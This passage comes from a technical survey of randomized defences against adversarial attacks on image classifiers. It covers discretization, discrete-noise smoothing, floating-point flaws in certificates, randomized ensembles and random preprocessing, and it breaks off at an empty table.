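Because the ImageNet certificates are so small, the case for randomized discretization rests on how well it withstands attacks. Rounding to the nearest centre has no useful gradient, so Zhang and Liang attacked a smooth substitute that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the centres. The weights fall off quickly with distance, so the nearest centre dominates. At each step, they averaged the gradient over many noisy copies to account for the randomness. They then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the rounded version.

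On MNIST, Zhang and Liang ran 40 attack steps, averaging 20 gradients at each. With ε = 0.1, their defence raised an ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 12.0 per cent to 94.4 per cent. It lowered the accuracy of a network already trained on adversarial examples, probably because that network had learned to handle unrounded images. Zhang and Liang also cite a method that trains the network to keep its output ranges narrow and achieves a certified accuracy of 97.7 per cent at an unstated ε.

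The ImageNet test used 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The organizers had removed pictures that networks often misclassified, so the undefended network scored 99.3 per cent on the clean versions, far above the usual ImageNet accuracy. Each attack took 10 steps and, against the randomized defences, averaged 100 gradients per step. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent, with ε in brightness levels.

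| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| JPEG compression | 22.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 32 | 57.3 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian noise and rounding to five colours | 56.0 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| Gaussian noise and weighted average of five colours | 60.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |

At ε = 1, rounding adds nothing to the benefit of the noise, but at ε = 4 it raises accuracy from 11.4 to 29.4 per cent. Rounding without noise gave very low accuracy, so the defence needs both.

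Zhang and Liang tested the version with the simplest theory, replacing the sampled colours with eight fixed ones and using the weighted average. Accuracy fell from 60.3, 48.8 and 30.5 per cent to 51.7, 33.6 and 15.9 per cent. This is not much better than Gaussian noise alone at the larger changes, and worse at ε = 1. Most of the gain therefore comes from fitting the colours to each picture.

They also ran the three best attacks from the competition at ε = 8 against a network trained on adversarial examples. For this test, they lowered σ to 16 and raised the number of colours to ten. Rounding gave an average accuracy of 72.4 per cent, compared with 68.2 for Gaussian noise and 55.1 for the best of the three leading competition defences. The attacks were not designed for this defence, so the results are only weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attacker. On clean images,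 the rounded version scored 88.6 per cent and the undefended network 97.1 per cent.

All the adaptive results come from the designers' own attack. A different loss function gave similar accuracies, and averaging more gradients strengthened the attack by less and less. But ten steps is few for a network with this much randomness. The results at ε = 4 are also far outside the range of any of the certificates.

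### Drawing the noise from the grid

Many phones and small devices run quantized networks, which store their weights and internal values as 8-bit whole numbers. Some chips cannot do any other arithmetic. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, designed a smoothed classifier for such hardware by replacing Gaussian noise with discrete Gaussian noise, which takes only whole numbers of levels. The probability of the value h is

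e^(−h²/(2σ²)) / S,

where S is the sum of the numerator over all whole numbers. This differs slightly from rounding Gaussian noise, as the probabilities for σ = 1 level show.

| Noise value | Discrete Gaussian | Rounded Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.383 |
| 1 or −1, each | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 2 or −2, each | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 3 or −3, each | 0.004 | 0.006 |

Lin and colleagues argue against rounding continuous noise for two reasons. Sampling it requires floating-point arithmetic, which the device may not have. The defender could store rounded noise in advance, but the rounding error adds randomness that is hard to account for in a proof.

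The second reason does not hold for ordinary images. A pixel is already a whole number of levels, so rounding the noise before adding it gives the same result as rounding the sum. Stored rounded noise therefore gives exactly the same radius as usual. Voracek and Hein prove this equivalence and build their method on it.

### Is the discrete certificate correct?

Lin and colleagues start their proof from the likelihood ratio. Shifting the noise by whole levels leaves the sum S unchanged, so the ratio has the same form as for continuous noise. It depends only on the sum of the noise values weighted by the attacker's changes. Their radius also has the same form as the Gaussian one, with Φ⁻¹ replaced by the corresponding function for discrete noise.

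Voracek and Hein could not verify this proof. The cumulative probability of discrete noise rises in steps, so a range of probabilities has the same inverse, but the proof treats each probability as if it had its own. The steps also mean that with σ = 1 level, the radius can only be a whole number, although raising two entries by one level each is a change of ℓ2 size 1.41.

The formula can certify a radius that is too large. For example, suppose σ is one level and the top class has a probability of 0.942. A single noise value is at most 1 with probability 0.941, so the inverse, by the usual convention, is 2 and the certified radius is two levels. Raising three entries by one level each is a change of size 1.73, which is within that radius. But the sum of the three noise values has a wider distribution than a single one, and the worst classifier returns the top class on only about 45 per cent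 of the attacked copies. The continuous formula gives a radius of 1.57, which is too small to certify this attack.

The excess is at most about one level, or 0.004 on the scale from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues used noise of about 31 levels or more, so it has almost no effect on their results. A defender who wants a strict guarantee can use rounded Gaussian noise instead.

### Accuracy and speed of the integer version

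Lin and colleagues compared three versions of the smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer network and 100,000 samples per image. The ordinary version uses full precision and Gaussian noise. The other two are 8-bit versions with a quantized network, one using discrete Gaussian noise and the other using continuous noise that is rounded afterwards. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

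| σ | ℓ2 radius | Full precision, Gaussian | 8-bit, discrete Gaussian | 8-bit, Gaussian then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 43 | 39 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33 | 28 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 18 | 9 |

The discrete version loses between one and five percentage points in these rows. The version with rounded noise does much worse at σ = 1, but the shape of the noise cannot explain this, because the noise then has a standard deviation of 255 levels and the discrete and rounded distributions are practically identical. The difference probably comes from another part of the procedure, such as how it handles noisy values outside the 8-bit range.

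Lin and colleagues describe certified accuracy as a share of the test set, but their formula divides by the number of images on which the classifier did not abstain. If they used the formula, their figures are somewhat too high for all three versions.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a desktop processor took 55.8 seconds with 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 194.4 seconds at full precision. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, the times were 29.5 and 159.9 seconds. On an iPhone 11, the full-precision version took over eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image. The speedup comes from the 8-bit arithmetic, because discrete noise does not reduce the number of network runs. Sampling discrete Gaussian noise is slow, taking more than three minutes for one batch of training images, so Lin and colleagues sampled a batch of noise in advance and shuffled it during training.

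### When rounding errors break the proof

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, about seven decimal digits in the usual 32-bit format. The Gaussian theorem assumes exact real numbers, and an attack that exploits rounding can succeed even when each error is tiny.

Suppose a machine stores numbers to three significant digits. Adding noise of −0.812 to a pixel of 0.824 gives 0.012. The pixel has three decimal places, and so does any noise that brings it near zero, so its noisy copies near zero are all multiples of 0.001. A black pixel, with value 0, plus noise of 0.0117 gives 0.0117, which the first pixel can never produce. A classifier can therefore use the last digits to distinguish noisy copies of the two pixels, even though their distributions overlap in exact arithmetic.

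Voracek and Hein turn this into a one-line classifier for a single pixel. It subtracts a known value, 210/255, from the noisy pixel, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the original noisy value. With σ = 0.5, it returned class 1 on practically all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, but on only 46 per cent of the copies of 0. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255. This certificate is false, because 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other class.

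The effect is stronger in images because the evidence from many entries adds up. Voracek and Hein found that most pixel values have another value at most two levels away for which at least 1 per cent of the noisy copies of the first could not have come from the second. If this holds for half of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is at most 0.99 to the power 1,536, or about two in ten million. The vote on one image therefore gives almost no information about the vote on the other.

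A classifier can use rounding errors to obtain fake certificates. One such classifier stores 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, divided into two classes, and recognizes their noisy copies from the rounding errors. Standard smoothing certified all 1,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, but each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier needs only standard network layers, so a dishonest company could add such a component to an ordinary network and pass a certification test on a known set of images.

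Nobody has shown that normally trained networks exploit rounding errors in this way, and Voracek and Hein found almost no difference between standard and repaired certificates for the networks they tested. They also point out that the problem was already known in differential privacy, where Mironov showed in 2012 that the last digits of Laplace noise can reveal private data.

### Errors in the radius itself

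Rounding can also affect the calculation of the radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers, whose certified radius has an exact formula. They moved the image toward the decision boundary by the certified radius, then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point numbers. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, but an attack of size 333.6087764918924 succeeded.

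With ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, Jin and colleagues broke the certificates of about half of their random linear classifiers, roughly the share for which rounding makes the radius too large. The success rate fell to about 5 per cent when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the size of the attack, which excludes attacks that seemed to fall within the radius only because their size was underestimated. They also broke certificates from programs that verify neural networks, including on 15.8 per cent of attacked MNIST images with one program.

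Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, because Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose rounding errors add up to about 1,000. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up. The defender then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

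Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on Gaussian smoothing that succeeded on up to 21.1 per cent of MNIST images showing a 0 or a 1. Voracek and Hein could not reproduce these results and doubt that rounding caused them. Jin and colleagues judged each attack by a majority vote over a limited number of noisy copies, without checking that the majority was statistically reliable. They also tried 1,000 candidates per image, so some could appear to succeed by chance.

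Their own figures support this explanation. At the highest noise level, the success rate fell from 21.1 per cent with 100 copies per vote to 4.8 per cent with 10,000. More copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error. These attacks are therefore weak evidence against smoothing, whereas Voracek and Hein's classifiers prove that its certificates can fail.

Interval arithmetic on the radius would not stop those classifiers. The radius formula is correct for them, but the noisy copies do not follow the distribution the theorem requires.

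### Sampling on the grid as the repair

Rounding the noisy image to whole levels removes the last digits that the fake classifiers read. This is not quite enough, because the program that generates Gaussian noise also makes rounding errors. Voracek and Hein therefore never generate Gaussian noise at all. They draw the rounded values directly:

1. Calculate the probability that Gaussian noise rounds to each whole number of levels, using software with arbitrary precision. Divide the whole numbers from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 into segments whose lengths match these probabilities.
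2. For each entry of the image, draw one of these whole numbers at random. The segment in which it falls gives the noise in levels.
3. If a draw lands exactly on the boundary of a segment, where the correct answer is uncertain, count that copy as a vote against the top class.
4. Add the noise to the image, limit the result to a wide fixed range, and run the network.

The result has the same distribution as Gaussian noise followed by rounding, so the standard radius applies. Rounding errors inside the network only change the base classifier, so they are harmless as long as the classifier's answer does not depend on earlier inputs. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet picture, the probability that any draw falls on an uncertain boundary is less than four in a million.

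For the single-pixel classifier, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, less than the distance of 0.82 to the black pixel. The repair makes little difference for ordinary networks. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 50.2 per cent with either method. This is expected, because rounding to the nearest level removes very little information when the noise has a standard deviation of over a hundred levels.

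The repair also takes almost no extra time if the defender uses the same noise for every image. On CIFAR-10, certification took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. Drawing new noise for each image raised this to 31.7 seconds. On ImageNet, with 10,000 copies, it raised the time from 8.7 to 129 seconds. Reusing the noise keeps each certificate valid, but the errors on different images are no longer independent, so one unlucky batch of noise could affect many certificates.

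The method is fast because every pixel starts on the grid, so all pixels can share one table of probabilities. If entries could take any real value, each would need its own table. To avoid this, the defender can round the input to a fine grid, certify the rounded input, and subtract the distance between the original and rounded inputs from the certified radius. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a grid spacing of 0.001, this lowers the radius by at most 0.028.

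## Can a random choice among a few classifiers beat one fixed classifier?

The schemes described so far randomize the input and usually take a vote over many runs of one network. A randomized ensemble instead picks one of a few classifiers for each input, with fixed probabilities, and runs it once.

Consider an image that two classifiers, A and B, both label correctly. One small change fools A and another fools B, but no permitted change fools both. Each classifier alone has an accuracy of 0 under attack on this image. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose the classifier after the attacker has settled on a change, the attack succeeds only half the time, so the accuracy under attack rises to one half.

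The gain disappears if a single permitted change fools both classifiers. If no permitted change fools A but one fools B, choosing between them with a fair coin also lowers accuracy, from 1 with A alone to one half.

The results below concern accuracy averaged over draws. They assume that the attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities but cannot predict the draw.

### When the coin helps

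*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) measures the advantage of a random choice with the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For each image, the gap is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single change can fool at once. In the example, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. The paper proves that, under attack, the mixture's error equals the average error of its members minus the average gap over all images.

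A mixture is therefore never worse than the average of its members, but it beats the best member only if the gap is large enough to offset the weaker members' errors. For some sets of classifiers the gap is always zero. Suppose one classifier answers "cat" inside a region and another does so inside a larger region around it. Any change that moves a cat picture out of the larger region also moves it out of the smaller one, so if an attacker can fool each classifier, a single change can fool both.

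*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an exact condition for two classifiers. Randomizing helps if and only if the share of images on which an attacker can fool each classifier separately, but not both with the same change, exceeds the difference between the two classifiers' errors under attack. Suppose A errs on 50 per cent of attacked images, B errs on 56 per cent, and the share is 10 per cent. The share exceeds the 6-point difference, so choosing between A and B with a fair coin lowers the error to ½(50 + 56 − 10) = 48 per cent. If B errs on 62 per cent instead, the coin gives 51 per cent, which is worse than A's 50, so the defender should use A alone.

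With two classifiers, the defender always does best by either choosing between them with equal probability or using only one. On images where the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change, the attacker targets the more probable one, so the error is the larger of the two probabilities. As the defender shifts probability from A to B, this error falls until both have one half and then rises. The error on all other images changes linearly, so the total error is lowest either at one half or at one of the ends. For three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the defender needs to check only ten combinations of probabilities.

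### The argument from game theory

Pinot and colleagues treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The defender chooses a classifier for a two-class problem, and the attacker chooses a change to each input, within a size limit. Their choices are an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own.

Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker, either for each input altered or for the average size of the changes, to represent limited computation or the risk of detection. Without this penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every input toward the boundary between the classes, even when that cannot change the label. In an example with two overlapping bell curves, they show that the ordinary boundary and this attack then form an equilibrium.

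With the penalty, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are in equilibrium. The attacker alters only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it, which leaves only the other class in a strip beside the boundary. The defender should then change its label for that strip, but this moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can never produce a perfect defence, because a new best attack always appears.

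Their main theorem is about mixing any fixed classifier with a second one, the best classifier against the best attack on the first. If the defender uses the first with a high enough probability and the second otherwise, the penalized error under the worst attack is strictly lower than with the first alone. In their toy data set, an attacker succeeds on 8 points against the ordinary classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against an even mixture.

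The theorem assumes that the attacker is penalized and doesn't randomize. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) drop both assumptions and prove that the lowest error a randomized defender can guarantee equals the highest error an attacker can force without seeing the classifier. Approximate equilibria therefore always exist when both players may randomize, and an exact one exists when the defender has a finite list of classifiers. Randomizing helps the attacker only when the attacker moves first, because one well-chosen change per image works just as well against a known mixture.

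Their introductory example places the data on a line. Half of the points are at 0 and labeled "minus". A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labeled "plus". The attacker may move any point by at most 1. The classifier Left answers "plus" only below −½, and Right only above ½. Each errs on a quarter of the points without an attack and on all of them under attack. Choosing between the two with a fair coin lowers the error under attack to three quarters, because the attacker must move each point at 0 either left or right, and either move fools only one of the classifiers.

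### The attack that made a mixture look strong

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a training method called boosted adversarial training:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. Attack it, and train another network in the ordinary way on the resulting adversarial examples.
3. Answer with the adversarially trained network with probability 0.8 and with the other one with probability 0.2.

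On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per entry, they reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Their clean accuracy was lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.83. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their accuracy under attack was 0.40, compared with 0.26 for adversarial training alone.

A short calculation shows that 0.55 was too high. The added network was not adversarially trained against attacks on itself, and Dbouk and Shanbhag assume it is vulnerable on every image. The adversarially trained network is vulnerable on at least 58 per cent of images, where the attacker can fool it and leave an accuracy of at most 0.2. On the other 42 per cent, the attacker can fool the added network and leave at most 0.8. The average accuracy is therefore at most 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 0.45.

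The test attack followed the gradient of the average loss, where the loss measures how wrong a network's answer is. Averaging over the randomness was the standard advice for attacking random defences, and with two networks the average can be computed exactly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) use linear classifiers to explain why this approach fails here. The averaged gradient is a weighted sum of the individual gradients, so the attack targets a classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

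Suppose an image has two entries, the attacker's change may have an ℓ2 size of at most 1, and the defender chooses between classifiers A and B by tossing a fair coin. A misclassifies the image once the first entry has been raised by 0.8, and B does so once the second entry has been raised by 0.8. An attack that follows the average of the two classifiers' gradients raises each entry by 0.71 and fools neither classifier. Raising only the first entry by 1 fools A and cuts the expected accuracy on this image to one half.

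Better optimization doesn't solve the problem. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the average loss is 0.65 for the useless diagonal change and 0.58 for the change that fools A, so an attack that maximizes average loss will prefer the useless change. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where adding a random starting point and ten restarts, which normally strengthen an attack, raised the mixture's measured accuracy from 61.10 to 62.95 per cent. If the two classifiers' gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack does not move at all.

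Their own attack, ARC, handles the classifiers one at a time:

1. Start with the most probable classifier and find the direction to its nearest boundary.
2. Combine that direction with the change found so far, choosing the weights so that the new change can cross the boundary, and rescale it to the permitted size.
3. Keep the new change if it does not raise the ensemble's average accuracy. Otherwise, go back to the old one.
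4. Move on to the next classifier.

For neural networks, ARC repeats this in small steps and approximates each network by a linear function at each step. If all members of a linear ensemble label an input correctly and some permitted change fools at least one of them, ARC provably finds such a change, though it might not be the most damaging one.

The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. The network is ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, except on ImageNet, where it is the larger ResNet-18. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

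| Data and largest change per entry | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, averaged-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| SVHN, 8 levels | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The mixture was worse than its adversarially trained member on every data set. Dbouk and Shanbhag got the same result with four other network architectures on CIFAR-10 and with changes limited in ℓ2 size. When they varied the probabilities and measured robustness with ARC, the best choice was always to give the adversarially trained network probability 1.

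They also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87 per cent accurate on adversarial examples made for the others, but failed completely on examples made for itself. When one of the three was drawn at random, accuracy was 43.36 per cent against the averaged-loss attack and 14.88 per cent against ARC. A network's resistance to changes designed for another network is therefore weak evidence that no single change fools both.

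Meunier and colleagues also trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and reported a gain of more than one percentage point over a single adversarially trained network. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They evaluated the mixtures with an adapted gradient attack before ARC existed, so such a small gain may not hold up against ARC.

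### Training a mixture that withstands ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) calculate how much a mixture could gain. They sort the members by error under attack, from lowest to highest, and divide each error by its position in the list. No choice of probabilities can bring the mixture's error below the smallest quotient. For boosted adversarial training, with errors of 58 and 100 per cent, the quotients are 58 and 50, so even a fair coin between ideally matched networks would leave an error of at least 50 per cent. A good ensemble needs members that are all about equally robust.

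The mixture's error also can't exceed that of its worst member. An ensemble that averages its members' scores has no such guarantee, because it can misclassify a perturbed input that every member classifies correctly.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, based on these results. It trains the first network adversarially. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples against the whole mixture, including itself, so that it doesn't become easy to attack. During training, BARRE also repeatedly attacks the mixture and shifts probability away from the networks that make the most errors. Because the error is a convex function of the probabilities, this process approaches the best probabilities, provided that the attack finds the worst changes to the inputs.

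The table compares BARRE with training several networks independently and drawing one at random. It gives percentage accuracy against ARC on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 levels.

| Network | One network | Independent networks, random draw | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

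Random choice raises robust accuracy here by 3.4 to 5.4 points and clean accuracy slightly. Most of the gain comes from having several adversarially trained networks, and BARRE's training adds 0.3 to 1.6 points. In theory, five networks with 58 per cent error each could reach 12 per cent together, but BARRE's error for ResNet-20 is about 53 per cent. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so a single change to an input usually fools several of them.

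BARRE's main advantage is that it needs less computation than a conventional ensemble, which runs every network and averages their scores. With four ResNet-20 networks, the conventional ensemble reached 46.34 per cent robust accuracy using 324 million operations per image, and BARRE reached 46.44 per cent using 81 million. Both have to store all four networks. The accuracy figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds, and the same researchers developed both the ARC attack and BARRE.

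### With two classes, some fixed classifier is at least as good

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some fixed classifier has an equal or lower error under attack. This result seems to contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues.

The proof converts the random classifier into a family of fixed ones. Let h be the probability that the random classifier predicts "plus" on a given input. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, one fixed classifier predicts "plus" whenever h is greater than t. Suppose the attacker can lower h as far as 0.3 on an input whose true label is "plus". The random classifier then errs with probability 0.7. The fixed classifiers that err are those with thresholds of 0.3 or more, which make up 70 per cent of the range. The same holds for "minus" inputs, where the attacker raises h. The random classifier's error under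 attack is therefore the average of the fixed classifiers' errors, so at least one fixed classifier does no worse than the random one.

In the example with points on a line, the coin toss between Left and Right answers "plus" with probability ½ at the two outer points and never at 0. A threshold below ½ gives a classifier that answers "plus" on both sides, and the attacker can fool it on every point. A threshold of ½ or more gives a classifier that always answers "minus", which errs only on the half of the points labelled "plus". These errors of 1 and ½ average to ¾, the error of the coin toss, so the classifier that always answers "minus" beats the coin toss.

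The defender could not choose that classifier because the list contained only Left and Right. This explains much of the apparent conflict. A mixture can beat every classifier in a limited set, such as all classifiers with a straight boundary. In another example by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, every straight boundary has an error under attack of at least one third, but a coin toss between two of them has an error of one quarter. If the set contains the unions and intersections of its members' "plus" regions, random choice gives no improvement.

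The penalty explains another part of the conflict, since Pinot and colleagues penalize the attacker for altering an input and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues do not. Suppose the penalty is 0.2, the defender uses a certain classifier with probability 0.9, and an attack on an image fools only that classifier. The attacker gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the defender drew the classifier first and announced it, the attacker would alter the image only when the vulnerable classifier came up, and would gain 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 on average. The proof with thresholds works only if these two numbers are equal, which is true only without a penalty. The theorem of Pinot and colleagues also compares the mixture only with the classifier it started from, not with every fixed classifier.

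For a randomized ensemble of M equally likely members, each fixed classifier outputs "plus" when more than a certain number of members do. For a network that adds random noise to its input, the fixed classifiers are smoothed classifiers whose threshold need not be one half. In both cases, voting is therefore at least as robust as a single random draw if there are two classes and the defender chooses the right threshold. Voting requires running every member, or very many noisy copies of the input, so a random draw can still be useful when computation is limited.

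### Three classes can make randomness necessary

The theorem fails with more than two classes. Imagine three images, of a cat, a dog and a fox, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each side is twice as long as the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker can move any two of the images to the midpoint between them, but cannot move all three to the same place.

A fixed classifier has to give each midpoint one label. To protect the cat, it must label both adjacent midpoints "cat", which makes the dog and the fox vulnerable. A fixed classifier can therefore protect at most one of the three images, so its accuracy under attack is at most one third.

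Now take two classifiers that label the corners correctly. Going around the triangle, one gives each midpoint the label of the corner before it, and the other gives it the label of the corner after it. An attacker can fool either one on all three images. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives each midpoint the label of each neighboring corner with probability one half. Accuracy under attack is therefore one half, higher than any fixed classifier's.

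This arrangement is impossible with two classes, because only images of different classes can conflict, and among any three images at least two share a class. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study such conflicts for data that consist of separate points. They connect the defender's task with set packing, the problem of choosing as many non-overlapping sets as possible. They identify three conditions the data must meet for randomness to help, and construct several data sets where it significantly lowers the best achievable error. Because these examples are constructed, they don't show whether real photographs meet such conditions.

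### A single draw of continuous noise

The continuous counterpart of a randomized ensemble is a network that adds noise to its input or internal values and answers after one run. Pinot and colleagues point out that this network is an infinite mixture, with one classifier for each possible value of the noise. Unlike a finite ensemble, it has a guarantee that holds whatever the underlying network, because the noisy copies of nearby images overlap.

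The guarantee limits how far an attack can lower the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5 and the attacker changes the image by 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. By the argument behind the smoothing theorem, a correct-answer probability of p can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 1). At least 61 per cent of draws therefore remain correct after the attack if p is 0.9, and at least 23 per cent if p is 0.6. A smoothed classifier would be certified against this attack for the image with p = 0.9 but not for the one with p = 0.6.

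In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and a guaranteed accuracy, averaged over images and random draws, of 0.45 against changes of ℓ2 size 0.5. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, the full-precision smoothed classifier certified 44 per cent of images at the same size, using 100,000 runs per image. The networks and measures differ, but one noisy run seems to give a similar guaranteed average accuracy.

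At almost the same ℓ2 size, 128/255, the boosted mixture had an accuracy of 55.44 per cent against ARC, and one adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 62.43 per cent against the standard gradient attack. Those figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy and 0.45 is a lower bound, so comparing them does not show which defence is more robust. A finite mixture has no comparable guarantee unless its members have their own certificates. Every member receives exactly the altered image, so the random draw does not prevent all members from failing on it.

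### Freezing the draws

A majority vote over frozen random settings stays close to the randomized classifier only if there are enough settings. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives the number needed, which grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For any one attack, the chance that the frozen settings poorly approximate the randomized classifier shrinks exponentially as their number grows. The vote has to work against every attack at once, so the defender needs enough settings to make the sum of these chances negligible.

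The logarithm can still be large. An attacker who may raise or lower each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries by one level, or leave it alone, has 3 to the power 3,072 options. The natural logarithm of this is about 3,400. The bound requires a number of settings proportional to that, and the network must run once per setting for every image. Training a network directly for a frozen set of draws might need fewer runs, but the theorem covers only repeated copies of the original random classifier.

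Freezing the tosses removes the gain from choosing between two classifiers by coin toss. In the triangle example, a majority vote over an odd number of frozen tosses always amounts to using one of the two classifiers for every image. The attacker can fool that classifier on all three images, so the accuracy under attack drops from one half to zero. A frozen vote works only for images that the random classifier labels correctly on clearly more than half of its draws under every permitted attack.

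## Do random transformations and random precision survive attacks designed for them?

A defender can also get many classifiers from a single network by randomly altering the image, the network's internal values or the precision of its arithmetic before each run. These defences have no certificates, so the only evidence for them comes from attacks.

### How each defence draws its randomness

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-tested several of these schemes in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues, 2018) resizes a 299 × 299 photograph to a random width between 200 and 330 pixels, places it at random on a black 331 × 331 background, and runs the network once, with about 775,000 possible combinations of width and position. Random cropping (Guo and colleagues, 2018) takes a vote over 30 squares of 90 × 90 pixels cut from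 random places in the photograph.

Random activation pruning (Dhillon et al., 2018) leaves the image unchanged and randomly sets some of each layer's internal values to zero, with a probability that depends on the size of each value.

On each run, BaRT (Raff and colleagues, 2019) randomly selects from 25 image transformations, such as blurring, swirling or rounding pixel values to a random number of levels, and applies the selected ones in random order. BaRT is only partly discrete because some settings, such as the strength of the swirl, come from a continuous range.

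Random precision switching changes how many bits the network uses for its numbers. If weights lie between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with 4 bits and 0.297 with 8, so each precision gives a slightly different classifier. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) observes that adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network at one precision often fail at another, so the defender switches precision at random, both in training and in use. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes a chip that supports the switching.

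*Double-Win Quant* reports large gains in robustness over full-precision networks. But a network that switches randomly among precisions is a randomized ensemble, and the ARC results showed that poor transfer of attacks between an ensemble's members is weak evidence of robustness. A convincing test has to attack all the precisions together.

### What makes an attack on a random defence fair

An attacker with access to the network usually follows its gradient, but a random defence changes the gradient from draw to draw. Suppose that raising a pixel's value lowers the correct class's score on 60 per cent of draws and raises it by the same amount on the other 40. An attacker who looks at one draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40 per cent of the time. Averaging the gradient over 25 draws cuts this to about 15 per cent, and averaging over 101 draws cuts it to 2 per cent.

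Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation." The attacker must choose a change before the defense makes its random draw, so they should raise the loss averaged over all draws. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients for individual draws, which the attacker can estimate by sampling.

Some defences also contain a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in randomized discretization. If the only colours are black and white, moving a pixel from 0.45 to 0.46 does not change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops, although moving the pixel to 0.51 would turn it white. The attacker can replace the step with a smooth one throughout the attack, or run the real step forwards and use a substitute only to compute the gradient. The substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged.

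Neither technique gives the attacker an unfair advantage. The attacker knows the list of transformations but not which one the defender will draw next, and the finished adversarial example must fool the real defence, including its rounding, on fresh draws. A bad approximation can only weaken the attack and make the defence look better than it is, as happened with the averaged-loss attack on randomized ensembles.

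### Results against transformations and pruning

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke the resizing, cropping and pruning defenses by averaging gradients over random draws. Gao and colleagues reran the same code with a single draw per step and, for cropping, a smaller step size. The table shows how many gradients each attack computed per image and the share of images on which it fooled the model.

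| Defence | Attack with averaging | Attack without averaging |
|---|---|---|
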